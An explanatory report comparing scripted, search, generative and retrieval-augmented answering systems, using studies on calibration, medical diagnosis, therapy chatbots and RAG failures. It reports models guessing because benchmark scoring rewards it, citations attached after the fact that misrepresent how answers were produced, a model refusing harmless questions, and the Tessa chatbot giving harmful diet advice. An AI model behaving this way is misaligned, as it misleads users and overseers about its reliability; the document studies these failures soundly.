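Jev can also be underconfident, as Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) found in *TypedBench* on most of their office tasks, such as giving support tickets a priority. Decision models are not clearly better calibrated than ordinary models, either. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that some language models that stated their confidence in words or numbers had a lower typical calibration error than Jev.

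Because the errors go in both directions, no single correction works everywhere. Zhuang and colleagues fitted a simple correction to 2,257 human-judged pairs of questions and passages. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The correction improved Jev's score from 0.213 to 0.147 on a later year's test, but on four collections from other fields it made the average slightly worse, from 0.197 to 0.214.

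Models that choose from a list of options can also fail when the right answer is missing. Sharma and colleagues replaced the right department with "none of the above" in the options for 54 support tickets, and Jev chose it only 56% of the time. Kev-9B, an open-weight decision model, chose it 98% of the time, so the weakness isn't inherent in the design. When Du and colleagues made the same change to clinical questions, accuracy fell for 21 of 23 models. Jev failed to choose "none of the above" on about 30% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Adding an "abstain" option to the original questions didn't help much, since Jev used it on fewer than 5% of them and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose by half a point at most.

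Small changes in the setup can also change a system's answers. Sharma and colleagues restated one priority rule in several ways without changing its meaning, and Jev's accuracy ranged from 71% to 95%. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven open-weight decision models and found that asking several questions in one request changed some models' answers. Delaunay also found that the separate "confidence" score these models return is just the top probability on a different scale, so checking both adds no protection.

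An organization should set its threshold using its own customers' questions, including plenty that its documents don't answer, and check the result on a separate set of questions. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the wording of the instructions or a large part of the text.

### Old pages and missing exceptions

A passage that matches the question perfectly can still give the customer the wrong rule. If the shop cuts its refund period for faulty goods from 60 days to 45, the old paragraph still matches the question as well as before, so a judge that compares only the two can't detect that the paragraph is out of date. If the old and new versions are both in the index, which one customers see may depend on how they phrase the question. As with rule systems, someone has to be responsible for keeping each passage current, including removing old text from both the index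 and the website. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on complete and accurate stored answers, and that keeping them current can take a lot of work.

Exceptions get lost because search software usually cuts documents into short passages. If it cuts between "We give refunds for 30 days after delivery" and "For faulty items, the period is 60 days", both passages are accurate, but the first on its own will mislead the customer with the faulty kettle. Staff can prevent this by keeping each rule and its exceptions in one passage, or by having the system show the whole section. They should also look for exceptions in other documents, since cutting the first document differently won't bring those in.

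Genuine text can do harm when someone applies it to the wrong point. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support. These errors came from AI tools in general, not just search systems, but checking only that the source exists would have caught none of them.

### What the user has to do

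Customers who are shown the right passage still have to decide whether a leak is a fault, find the delivery date and count the days. People who struggle with official language, or who are reading on a phone in a hurry, may get this wrong. Their mistakes won't appear in the system's error rate, because the system showed the right passage.

Search alone burdens some users more than others. Lawyers have to read any authority they cite, so a search that takes them straight to the text leaves them little extra work. A benefit claimant has no legal training and may need a direct answer more than an accurate paragraph. But a reader who sees the original wording can notice that it concerns unwanted goods, which a written "no" would not reveal.

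An organization choosing between search and a chat assistant should test how people use each. It could give two groups of typical users the same questions, then compare their decisions and the time they take. Some questions should be ones the assistant gets wrong, because a faster answer doesn't help users who accept an error that the original text would have prevented. If people find the right paragraph but miscount the days it allows, the organization can keep the paragraph and add a date calculator beneath it.

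## What can free generation do that rules and search cannot, and at what risk?

Suppose the owner of the leaking kettle writes: "My sister gave me this for my birthday. She ordered it six weeks ago but it turned up late, and now there's a puddle every morning. I haven't got the receipt." The message doesn't contain the words "refund", "faulty" or "delivery". A scripted flow would need a branch for a late-arriving gift with no receipt. A search might find separate pages on gifts, faults and receipts, which the customer would have to combine. A language model can write a single reply that treats the puddle as a fault, includes a question about the missing delivery date, and deals with the gift and the receipt.

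This ability matters most to people who don't know the official terms. A claimant who knows they need a "mandatory reconsideration request" can probably find the form without help, but one who knows only that their payments stopped on Tuesday has to describe what happened, which a menu doesn't allow.

RAG and hybrid systems share this skill with language, but only free generation depends entirely on the model's own knowledge. That knowledge can be extensive in subjects covered by thousands of textbooks. Medicine is a fair place to look for the benefits because it is one of those subjects and researchers have tested both scripted and generative systems in health.

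### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system runs several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) describes. Physicians worked through the same kind of case one step at a time. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

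| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% correctly and physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists, and in a real hospital many of the very hard cases would go to specialists or a team, so the 47-point gap exaggerates the system's advantage over normal care. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap on those is still 33 points. Physicians scored 14 points higher when they searched textbooks and online references, a useful gain but far smaller than the system's lead.

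Most of that lead seems to come from the language models themselves. IT之家 reports that stronger models accounted for much of the improvement and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents added to it. In a 2025 version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the arrangement raised the accuracy of models from various companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, included real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly connected a patient's symptoms with a history of lupus in the medical records, because lupus can inflame the heart. A rule system could make that connection only if someone had written a rule for it, and a search of the records would have found the word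 "lupus" without explaining why it mattered.

These patients had already been treated, though, so the model's answers couldn't affect their care. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, reviews comparisons of AI with physicians and notes that most use simulated or tidily written cases, which can't establish that a system is safe or effective with real patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly.

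### When members of the public ask

People who consult a chatbot at home decide what to tell it and what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

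When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but in conversation with participants they did so in only 66% to 73%. The participants who used the models included a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had significantly higher odds of naming one, at 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models.

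On the more important question of what to do, the models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

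A scripted flow for headaches would ask everyone whether the pain came on suddenly, so it wouldn't depend on a frightened person knowing which symptom to mention. A model can ask the same question, and MAI-DxO's results suggest that newer systems are good at choosing what to ask. But MAI-DxO got its answers from a simulation, and real patients can forget symptoms or ignore advice.

The chatbots in the UK study date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. One of them, Command R+, searched the internet before answering, which made it a form of RAG, but its users did no better than the others. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether their users will benefit. Their doubt is reasonable because the models in the study already identified a relevant condition in nearly every case, and most of the loss occurred in the exchange between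 model and user.

Organizations that test a chatbot with simulated customers may overestimate how well it will serve real ones. In the same study, language models playing the patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores for each scenario had no relationship with those of human users. Exam scores were also a poor guide, since people succeeded less than 20% of the time in some scenarios where a model had scored above 80% on related exam questions.

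### Scripted and generated therapy

The mental-health chatbot Woebot chose among replies its staff had written in advance. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile tested it in a 2017 trial, and Darcy founded the company that made it. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, which instead writes its own replies after training on examples of good therapeutic practice. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report a trial of it in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*.

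| | Woebot (scripted) | Therabot (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 young adults who reported symptoms of depression or anxiety | 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder |
| Length | Two weeks | Four weeks, then four more without daily prompts |
| Comparison group | An e-book on depression | A waiting list |
| Result | Depression fell more than in the e-book group, while anxiety fell about equally in both | Symptoms fell more than in the waiting-list group for all three conditions |

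Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions among Therabot users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These large reductions include more than the chatbot's effect, since people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve a little anyway. Comparing users with the waiting-list group accounts for that improvement, but not for the encouragement people get from receiving any treatment at all. Woebot's comparison was harder because its control group received something to read.

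None of these trials compared Woebot with Therabot. The participants, length of treatment and comparison groups all differed, so we can't conclude from Therabot's larger effects that generated conversation works better than a script. A trial that randomly assigned similar patients to Woebot or Therabot could test this.

The best argument for Therabot is that many of its users would otherwise have no therapist. Almost 75% of them were receiving no other treatment, and Dartmouth says the US averages 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety per available provider. Users sent an average of 260 messages and often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night.

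Staff also watched over them, and had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correct 13 inappropriate replies, including medical advice. Assuming one reply per message, that is about one correction for every 2,000 replies, but also about one for every eight users. An organization that reports only the first figure will make the risk sound very small, even though a person in treatment sends hundreds of messages. Heinz, who led the study, said that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back", and that no generative system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

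The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa gave harmful advice without that kind of supervision. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered it as a scripted prevention program, and an earlier trial with 700 women had found a small but lasting reduction in concerns about weight and shape compared with a waiting list. Cass, which ran the software, later added a generative AI feature for answering questions. In May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell published replies in which Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week and cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day. The association took Tessa offline within days and said it hadn't known about the change. Cass said the contract allowed it.

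Tessa's advice was dangerous for people seeking help with an eating disorder, but it was not a hallucination in the ordinary sense. Doctors give similar advice to some patients who need to lose weight, so a check against reliable medical sources might have passed it. The association had chosen a scripted system whose replies clinicians could read in advance, but a software update removed that protection. Organizations that buy a scripted chatbot should therefore require the supplier to get their approval before adding generated text.

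The scripted version also had problems. Its developers had found that it could respond to unexpected messages with misplaced praise, which is risky when the message describes harmful behavior. A generative system is better at interpreting such messages, but it can give a bad reply that nobody has reviewed.

### Why models guess

A model asked for a particular shop's refund period usually gives a number even if it has never seen the policy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces this behavior to two stages of a model's development.

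Developers first train a model on text. The model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If the training text mentions a birthday only once, or never, the model has little evidence for the right date and will still assign some probability to every date. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved that a model that predicts text well will produce some false statements of this kind even if everything in its training text is true. The error rate depends on how many such facts appear just once. If a fifth of the birthdays appear just once, the model should get roughly a fifth or more of birthdays wrong at this stage. Developers then train it further, which can reduce the errors.

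The second stage is testing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets six right and scores 76. It ranks higher despite making 24 false statements, so developers who train models to do well on such tests end up rewarding guesses.

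A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If each wrong answer costs w points and the model has a probability p of being right, a guess is worth on average

p − w × (1 − p)

which is better than the zero points for abstaining only when p is greater than w ÷ (1 + w). With no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of three points, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. In the example, even a one-point penalty would cut the guesser's score to 52, well below 70. Kalai and colleagues want the most influential existing tests to change their scoring, since adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive in place.

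Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and a company that trains models can reward abstention even if other organizations' leaderboards don't. But the diagnosis fits the evidence in the previous section, where most generative models picked a wrong legal holding rather than "none of these". It also suggests an easy way for organizations to improve their own tests. They can decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and subtract that many points for each wrong answer.

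Better scoring helps an organization choose a model, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. Telling models to abstain helps only partly. Demir cites a study in which most models, told to stop if they had no factual basis for a legal argument, wrote one anyway. Training models to reason isn't a reliable fix either. The AbstentionBench test found in 2025 that it can make them worse at abstaining.

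### Error rates without documents

How often current models hallucinate depends so much on what people ask that no single rate applies. They make few errors on questions with well-known answers but many on obscure facts.

Law has some of the clearest figures. A 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues found that general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time, counting any answer that conflicted with the facts of the court case as a hallucination. Those models are now very old. In October 2026, Demir gave newer models only the citation of a case, with no text from the court's opinion, and asked which of five holdings belonged to it. The strongest picked correctly about three times in four, while guessing would be right one time in five. That is impressive recall, but a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a case doesn't get five options that include the right one.

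An organization can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will reduce a particular kind of error. Demir reports that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent decline in hallucinated legal citations, which have already led courts to sanction lawyers. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and OpenAI has released several models since, so the result may not hold for its latest models.

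Longer answers give a model more chances to make mistakes. *ListQA* (2026) tests factual knowledge with questions whose answers are lists, and scores them with F1, which falls when a model adds a wrong item or omits a right one. If the full list has ten items and a model gives five, three of them correct, it scores 0.4. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, scored 0.35, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.25 for the older Sonnet 4.5. These scores are not hallucination rates, because F1 combines omissions with errors, but they suggest that a model's memory is a poor source for requests such as "list every benefit I can claim."

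### Right once, or right every time

A model that scores well on one try can still be unreliable, even on easy questions. Humanity's First Exam, the Google benchmark described earlier, tested models without search or other tools. The five best scored 96–98% on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each.

Kelly and colleagues calculated this by asking each question six times. If a model is right five times out of six, its single-try score is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and five of them avoid the wrong one, so the chance that all four are correct is one in three. The researchers then multiplied the chances for the four versions together, so one unreliable version is enough to make the whole group's score low.

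Requiring a model to be right every time makes small differences between models look much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when both had to be right every time. A few of those points came from Opus refusing harmless questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. The amount of reasoning also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, lost between 18 and 20 points on the stricter measure at its low reasoning setting, while Gemini 4 Neon barely changed. An organization that tests a model at its highest reasoning setting and then lowers it to save money may be running a much less reliable system than the one it approved.

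Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question twice and comparing the answers would also catch almost none of its mistakes. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and allowing four tries at each question raised its success rate only to 97.9%. For nearly every question, its answers were either all correct or all wrong.

Individual people answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people got right. The best models therefore beat a typical person on a single try. Nobody asked a person 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

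People and models find different things difficult. In one study, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Questions that all four participants answered correctly were no easier for the models than those that one participant missed. A manager therefore can't conclude from a chatbot's good answers to a few hard questions that it will handle easy ones.

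In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, overlooking the detail that had changed. This is a particular risk for organizations with unusual rules. If most shops give refunds for 30 days but one allows 60 for faulty goods, a model relying on its training data will probably answer 30 for that shop too. Giving the model the shop's policy should help, although extra documents can also make a strong model less accurate.

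## Why does a model still go wrong when it is given documents to answer from?

RAG puts the shop's refund policy into the model's input before the model answers. That removes the most obvious reason for a wrong answer, but the policy goes through several stages before it reaches the customer, and an error at any stage carries over to the next.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval on 200 questions, half from real patients and half modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the answers. The share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error was 68% without retrieval and 62% with it.

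That is a difference of 12 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Both models are old. The study is still valuable because the experts judged the search results and citations as well as the answers. Most studies grade only the answer, and Zhao (2026), in a review of health-care RAG, calls for more testing of each layer separately.

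| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Web pages, PDFs, scans | Plain text | Words, digits or formatting get lost |
| Splitting | Plain text | Short passages | A rule loses its exception |
| Searching | The question and the index | Candidate passages | The right passage is missing |
| Ranking | Candidate passages | A shortlist | Irrelevant passages come near the top |
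| Selecting evidence | The question and the shortlist | The passages the model uses | The model uses the wrong ones |
| Writing | Those passages and the model's own knowledge | An answer | The answer misapplies a fact or omits one |
| Citing | The answer and the passages | References | A reference doesn't support its sentence |

The model usually selects evidence and writes its answer in one process that nobody can observe directly, so Kim and colleagues used the passages it cited to estimate which ones it had selected.

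### Preparing and splitting the documents

Many policies exist only as PDFs or scans, which software has to convert into text. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone had crossed out a 90-day deadline and replaced it with 60 days. The software read every character correctly but dropped the crossing-out, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model's answer didn't identify which deadline applied and attributed the conflict to "drafting errors". Across documents whose formatting affected the meaning in this way, text recognition scored 82.9% on average, but only 52.8% of the answers were right.

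Counting wrong characters is a poor test of document parsing, because a refund page could lose one word in 500 and state the opposite rule. *ParseBench-2* (2026) instead ranks errors by severity and treats a lost "not" or a single changed digit as critical.

The software then splits the text into passages, often called chunks. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that if a long document had only a single embedding, its main themes would obscure its details. The heart-medicine system in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* split 123 textbooks and guidelines into chunks of up to 500 tokens, with a 20% overlap so that text near a boundary appeared in both chunks.

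Splitting documents into chunks of a fixed length can separate a rule from its exception, such as one for faulty goods, so the search system may find only the rule. Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, asked 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery and changed only how the software split the reference text. Doctors rated 50% of answers at least somewhat accurate when the software cut the text at about 1,000 characters, and 87% when it started a new chunk at each change of topic and gave each chunk a short heading. This was a small test of the researchers' own method on one reference text, using a model that is now very old, so other organizations shouldn't expect the same gain.

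Many systems overlap their chunks, repeating the end of one at the start of the next, but *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) recommends avoiding overlap and splitting at the ends of sentences. An organization can decide whether to use overlap for its own documents by checking whether its most important rules and their exceptions end up in the same chunk.

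### Measuring the search

Three measures show how well the search worked. Suppose the shop's system returns four passages for each question, and staff have listed the facts a good answer needs. The answer to the kettle question needs three: faulty items have a 60-day limit, the 60 days start at delivery, and the shop pays the postage. One passage contains the first two facts, and the other three are irrelevant. A second customer asks about returning a gift. That answer needs two facts, and none of the four passages contains either.

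- **Precision** is the share of returned passages that are relevant. Here it is one in eight, or 12.5%.
- **Miss rate** is the share of questions with no relevant passage at all. Here it is one in two, or 50%.
- **Coverage** is the share of required facts that appear in at least one returned passage. Here it is two in five, or 40%.

Low coverage is more serious than low precision because the model has to supply the missing facts from memory or leave them out. Low precision isn't always a problem, since one good passage among 16 may contain everything the answer needs.

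Kim and colleagues' search did badly on all three. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, 31% of questions had no relevant passage, and the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts. (The first version of the paper gave 33% for coverage.) The experts were strict, counting a passage on the right topic as relevant only if it helped to support a required fact. That standard is reasonable for a system that is supposed to answer from its sources.

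Sometimes the search returned text on the wrong topic. For the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", it found passages about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then described the comics character. A person would have noticed at once that these passages were useless, but the model had received them as the material for its answer.

A better search model may not be enough. Kim and colleagues also tried a keyword search and a newer embedding model, and neither was consistently best. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the length of an embedding limits how many different sets of passages a search can return as its top results. A search may therefore never return some combinations, however the user words the question. This matters when a rule is on one page and its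 exception is on another.

### More passages, more distractions

The ranking stage determines which passages the model receives. In Kim and colleagues' study, the top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of patients' questions and 82% of exam-style ones. When the model received 16 passages, the share of questions with no relevant passage fell to 25% and 37%, but the model also received many more irrelevant passages.

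*The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that irrelevant passages reduced accuracy even when the model also had a passage containing the answer, and that higher-ranked irrelevant passages were more likely to distract it. This makes sense, because passages rank highly when they resemble the question. For the kettle question, the general paragraph on 30-day refunds is more likely to mislead the model than a page about gift cards.

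*A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies* found that quality fell once the retrieved text exceeded about 2,500 tokens, roughly four or five pages. Newer models can accept far more text, but an organization should still test whether each extra passage improves the answers.

### Using the wrong evidence

GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer. It also left useful passages uncited. The retrieved passages covered 40.7% of the required facts, but the cited ones covered only 30.6%.

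A patient asked, "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" GPT-4o, using retrieval, answered that 400 mg was the safest dose. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg of ibuprofen, the drug in Advil, as a standard adult dose. But those studies compared products or tested safety in particular settings, and didn't establish that 400 mg was the safest amount for this patient. A check that only looked for the number in the sources would have passed the answer.

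In another case, GPT-4o without retrieval correctly judged a hormone level of 28 to be normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal because a retrieved passage gave an upper limit of 25, which didn't apply to the patient in the question. A shop's system could make the same kind of mistake by applying the refund period for one type of product to another.

Instructions can also make a model rely too heavily on its documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a model told to answer only from the retrieved text was about six points less accurate than when it had no text at all. The model could correctly name Colin Kaepernick's team from memory, but under this instruction it replied "Not enough information" when the search had missed the relevant passage. Given only irrelevant passages, it abstained all 147 times.

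A model that relies only on the documents it is given may needlessly fail to answer a question about American football that it could have answered from memory. That reliance is right for a question about a shop's refund period, since whatever the model remembers probably comes from another shop, but it is dangerous when the documents are wrong. *RAGStress* (2026) deliberately degraded the documents given to five models, without telling the models to be suspicious, and reported effects of 10 to 71 percentage points.

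### Repairing the search and filtering the results

Kim and colleagues then added two steps. The first is query rewriting, in which the model drafts its reasoning about the question and the software searches with that draft. For the customer with "a puddle every morning", the draft might mention a leak, a fault and a refund, which are the words the policy uses. The second is evidence filtering, in which another model removes passages that don't contain the information needed.

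In one test, rewriting raised the share of retrieved passages that the filter judged relevant from 13% to 32%. Building the filter was harder, because GPT-4o kept only about a third of the relevant passages when the researchers prompted it to filter them. They therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' judgments. It kept about two-thirds of the relevant passages, but about four in ten of the passages it kept were irrelevant.

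They tested the repaired system on 2,374 medical exam questions with nine models, and on 1,278 published clinical cases with four of those models. Each case describes a patient, and the model has to give the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Exam: no retrieval | Exam: ordinary RAG | Exam: repaired RAG | Cases: no retrieval | Cases: ordinary RAG | Cases: repaired RAG |
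|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 | – | – | – |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | – | – | – |
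| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

The repaired version beat ordinary RAG in every comparison, so the extra steps were worth adding to a system that already used retrieval. The results are less clear on whether to use retrieval at all. Ordinary RAG made six of the nine models worse on the exam questions, and even with the repaired version, the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, scored slightly lower than they did with no documents.

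Other studies also found little benefit from ordinary RAG. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten medical datasets and found that retrieval typically changed scores by only one or two points. *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* found that four open models consistently did better without retrieval.

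### Why the strongest model lost the most

GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 points on the clinical cases with ordinary RAG, more than any other model. It had the least to gain from the documents because it would get about 85 out of 100 cases right without them. Retrieval could correct at most 15 answers but could spoil any of the other 85. If it corrected three and spoiled eight, the score would fall by five points. Llama-3.1-8B gets only about 55 right without documents, so retrieval could correct up to three times as many answers.

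The repair removed many of the distractions, and GPT-5.4's loss shrank to 1.0 point. One likely reason for the remaining loss is that the filter was built on Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, which would have let through some misleading passages and removed some useful ones. A one-point gap could also be chance. Either way, the extra searching and filtering did not help GPT-5.4 on these cases.

Kim and colleagues reply that benchmarks rarely test new guidelines, local protocols or patient records, where retrieval matters most. Their argument is convincing, though limited. The knowledge needed for exam questions and published cases probably appears many times in a strong model's training data, unlike one hospital's rules for ordering a scan.

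*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested models with open-ended questions about the diagnoses, doses and monitoring rules in Brazil's national treatment guidelines. A mid-sized open model from 2024 got 27.9% right from memory and 86.7% when it could search the guidelines. Without the guidelines, the best of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.0%. The open model reached only 58.2% when keyword search replaced embeddings, so the benefit depended heavily on the search method.

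This test favored retrieval because the researchers wrote every question from a guideline, so an answer always existed. They also didn't give the guidelines to the frontier models, so the test doesn't show how much a strong model would gain from them. However, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a similar pattern. They saw a clear improvement only on questions based on medical research papers, when the models could search summaries of such papers.

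A strong model can still lack particular facts. *MDIA* (2026) attributed 62.8% of a medical AI agent's zero scores to missing knowledge, such as a 2017 update to guidance on preventing heart infections. The agent's developers expected retrieval to raise its overall score by three to five points.

An organization should therefore give the model its own policies and records, which the model can't have learned reliably, and be more cautious about adding general reference works. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether retrieval helps on a small set of questions. They also propose systems that search only when the model's training seems insufficient to answer. That would avoid many needless distractions, but it requires the model to detect when it can't answer reliably, and models that guess when they should abstain do this poorly.

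### What a citation proves

*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that add references while they write and models that look for them after finishing the answer. Neither method guarantees that the source supports the sentence. The model generates the references too, and it can attach one to the wrong sentence, choose a passage that is merely on the same topic, or make one up.

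Kim and colleagues found that about 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's didn't come from the retrieved passages. Of these, they couldn't find 13% of GPT-4o's or 77% of Llama's online, and many of the missing references had invented titles or authors. Most of GPT-4o's references were to real passages, but more than half of those passages were irrelevant.

When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, 95.2% of its statements were still correct, compared with 97.1% when it cited a relevant one. A user who sees a numbered reference beside a sentence will probably assume that the reference supports it, whether or not the sentence is true.

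Even when a cited document supports a sentence, it may have had no influence on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term post-rationalization for cases where the model generates an answer without using the documents, then cites one that seems to support it. One sign is that a model will cite a document that merely happens to contain the words of its answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. Training the model with rewards for correct answers didn't reduce the rate.

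Even when the cited page supports an answer, the organization should care how the model arrived at it, though a customer may not. An answer written from memory may stay the same when the organization's policy changes. Suppose a model writes "60 days" from memory and cites the shop's page, which gives the same number. The answer passes every check, but when the shop cuts the period to 45 days, the model may go on writing 60 and citing the same page. Staff can test for this by changing the number in a private copy of the document and checking whether the answer changes too.

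### Facts that never reach the answer

The 30-day answer to the kettle question is true but incomplete, and it could pass a review because an omission leaves the reviewer no statement to check. A groundedness check, which compares the statements in an answer with the retrieved text, would also give this one a perfect score.

Facts can disappear at any stage of processing. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes software that read a company's environmental, social and governance ratings and dropped the "Social" label and its 25% weight, but kept the surrounding labels and all three scores. Later stages could not detect the omission.

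A model can also leave out a required fact when the search has found the right passage. When GPT-4o cited a retrieved passage containing such a fact, its answers scored only 71.7% for including these facts, compared with 68.2% for the same facts without retrieval. When the search found the passage but GPT-4o didn't cite it, the score fell from 65.3% without retrieval to 60.6% with retrieval, apparently because other passages led the model to omit facts it would otherwise have mentioned.

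For Llama, the largest drop, from 51.3% to 44.8%, was on facts that the search missed. Retrieval can therefore make an answer less complete, because the model writes about what the search returned and leaves out facts it could have given without retrieval.

Kim and colleagues could measure these losses only because they had a list of required facts for each question, taken from an expert's answer. An organization can do the same on a smaller scale by having someone who knows the policy list what a good answer must include. That person should write the list before seeing the system's answer, because omissions are hard to notice in a fluent answer. If the list for the leaking kettle includes the 60-day limit for faulty goods, a reviewer will reject an answer that mentions only the 30-day limit.

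## How often do retrieval-augmented systems give wrong answers?

Published error rates for RAG vary widely, even within one study. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on legal questions, and their main results range from 1.2% to 48.3%. Some systems were much better than others, but these two figures aren't directly comparable because the lower one is a percentage of statements and the higher one is a percentage of answers.

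### Counting statements or counting answers

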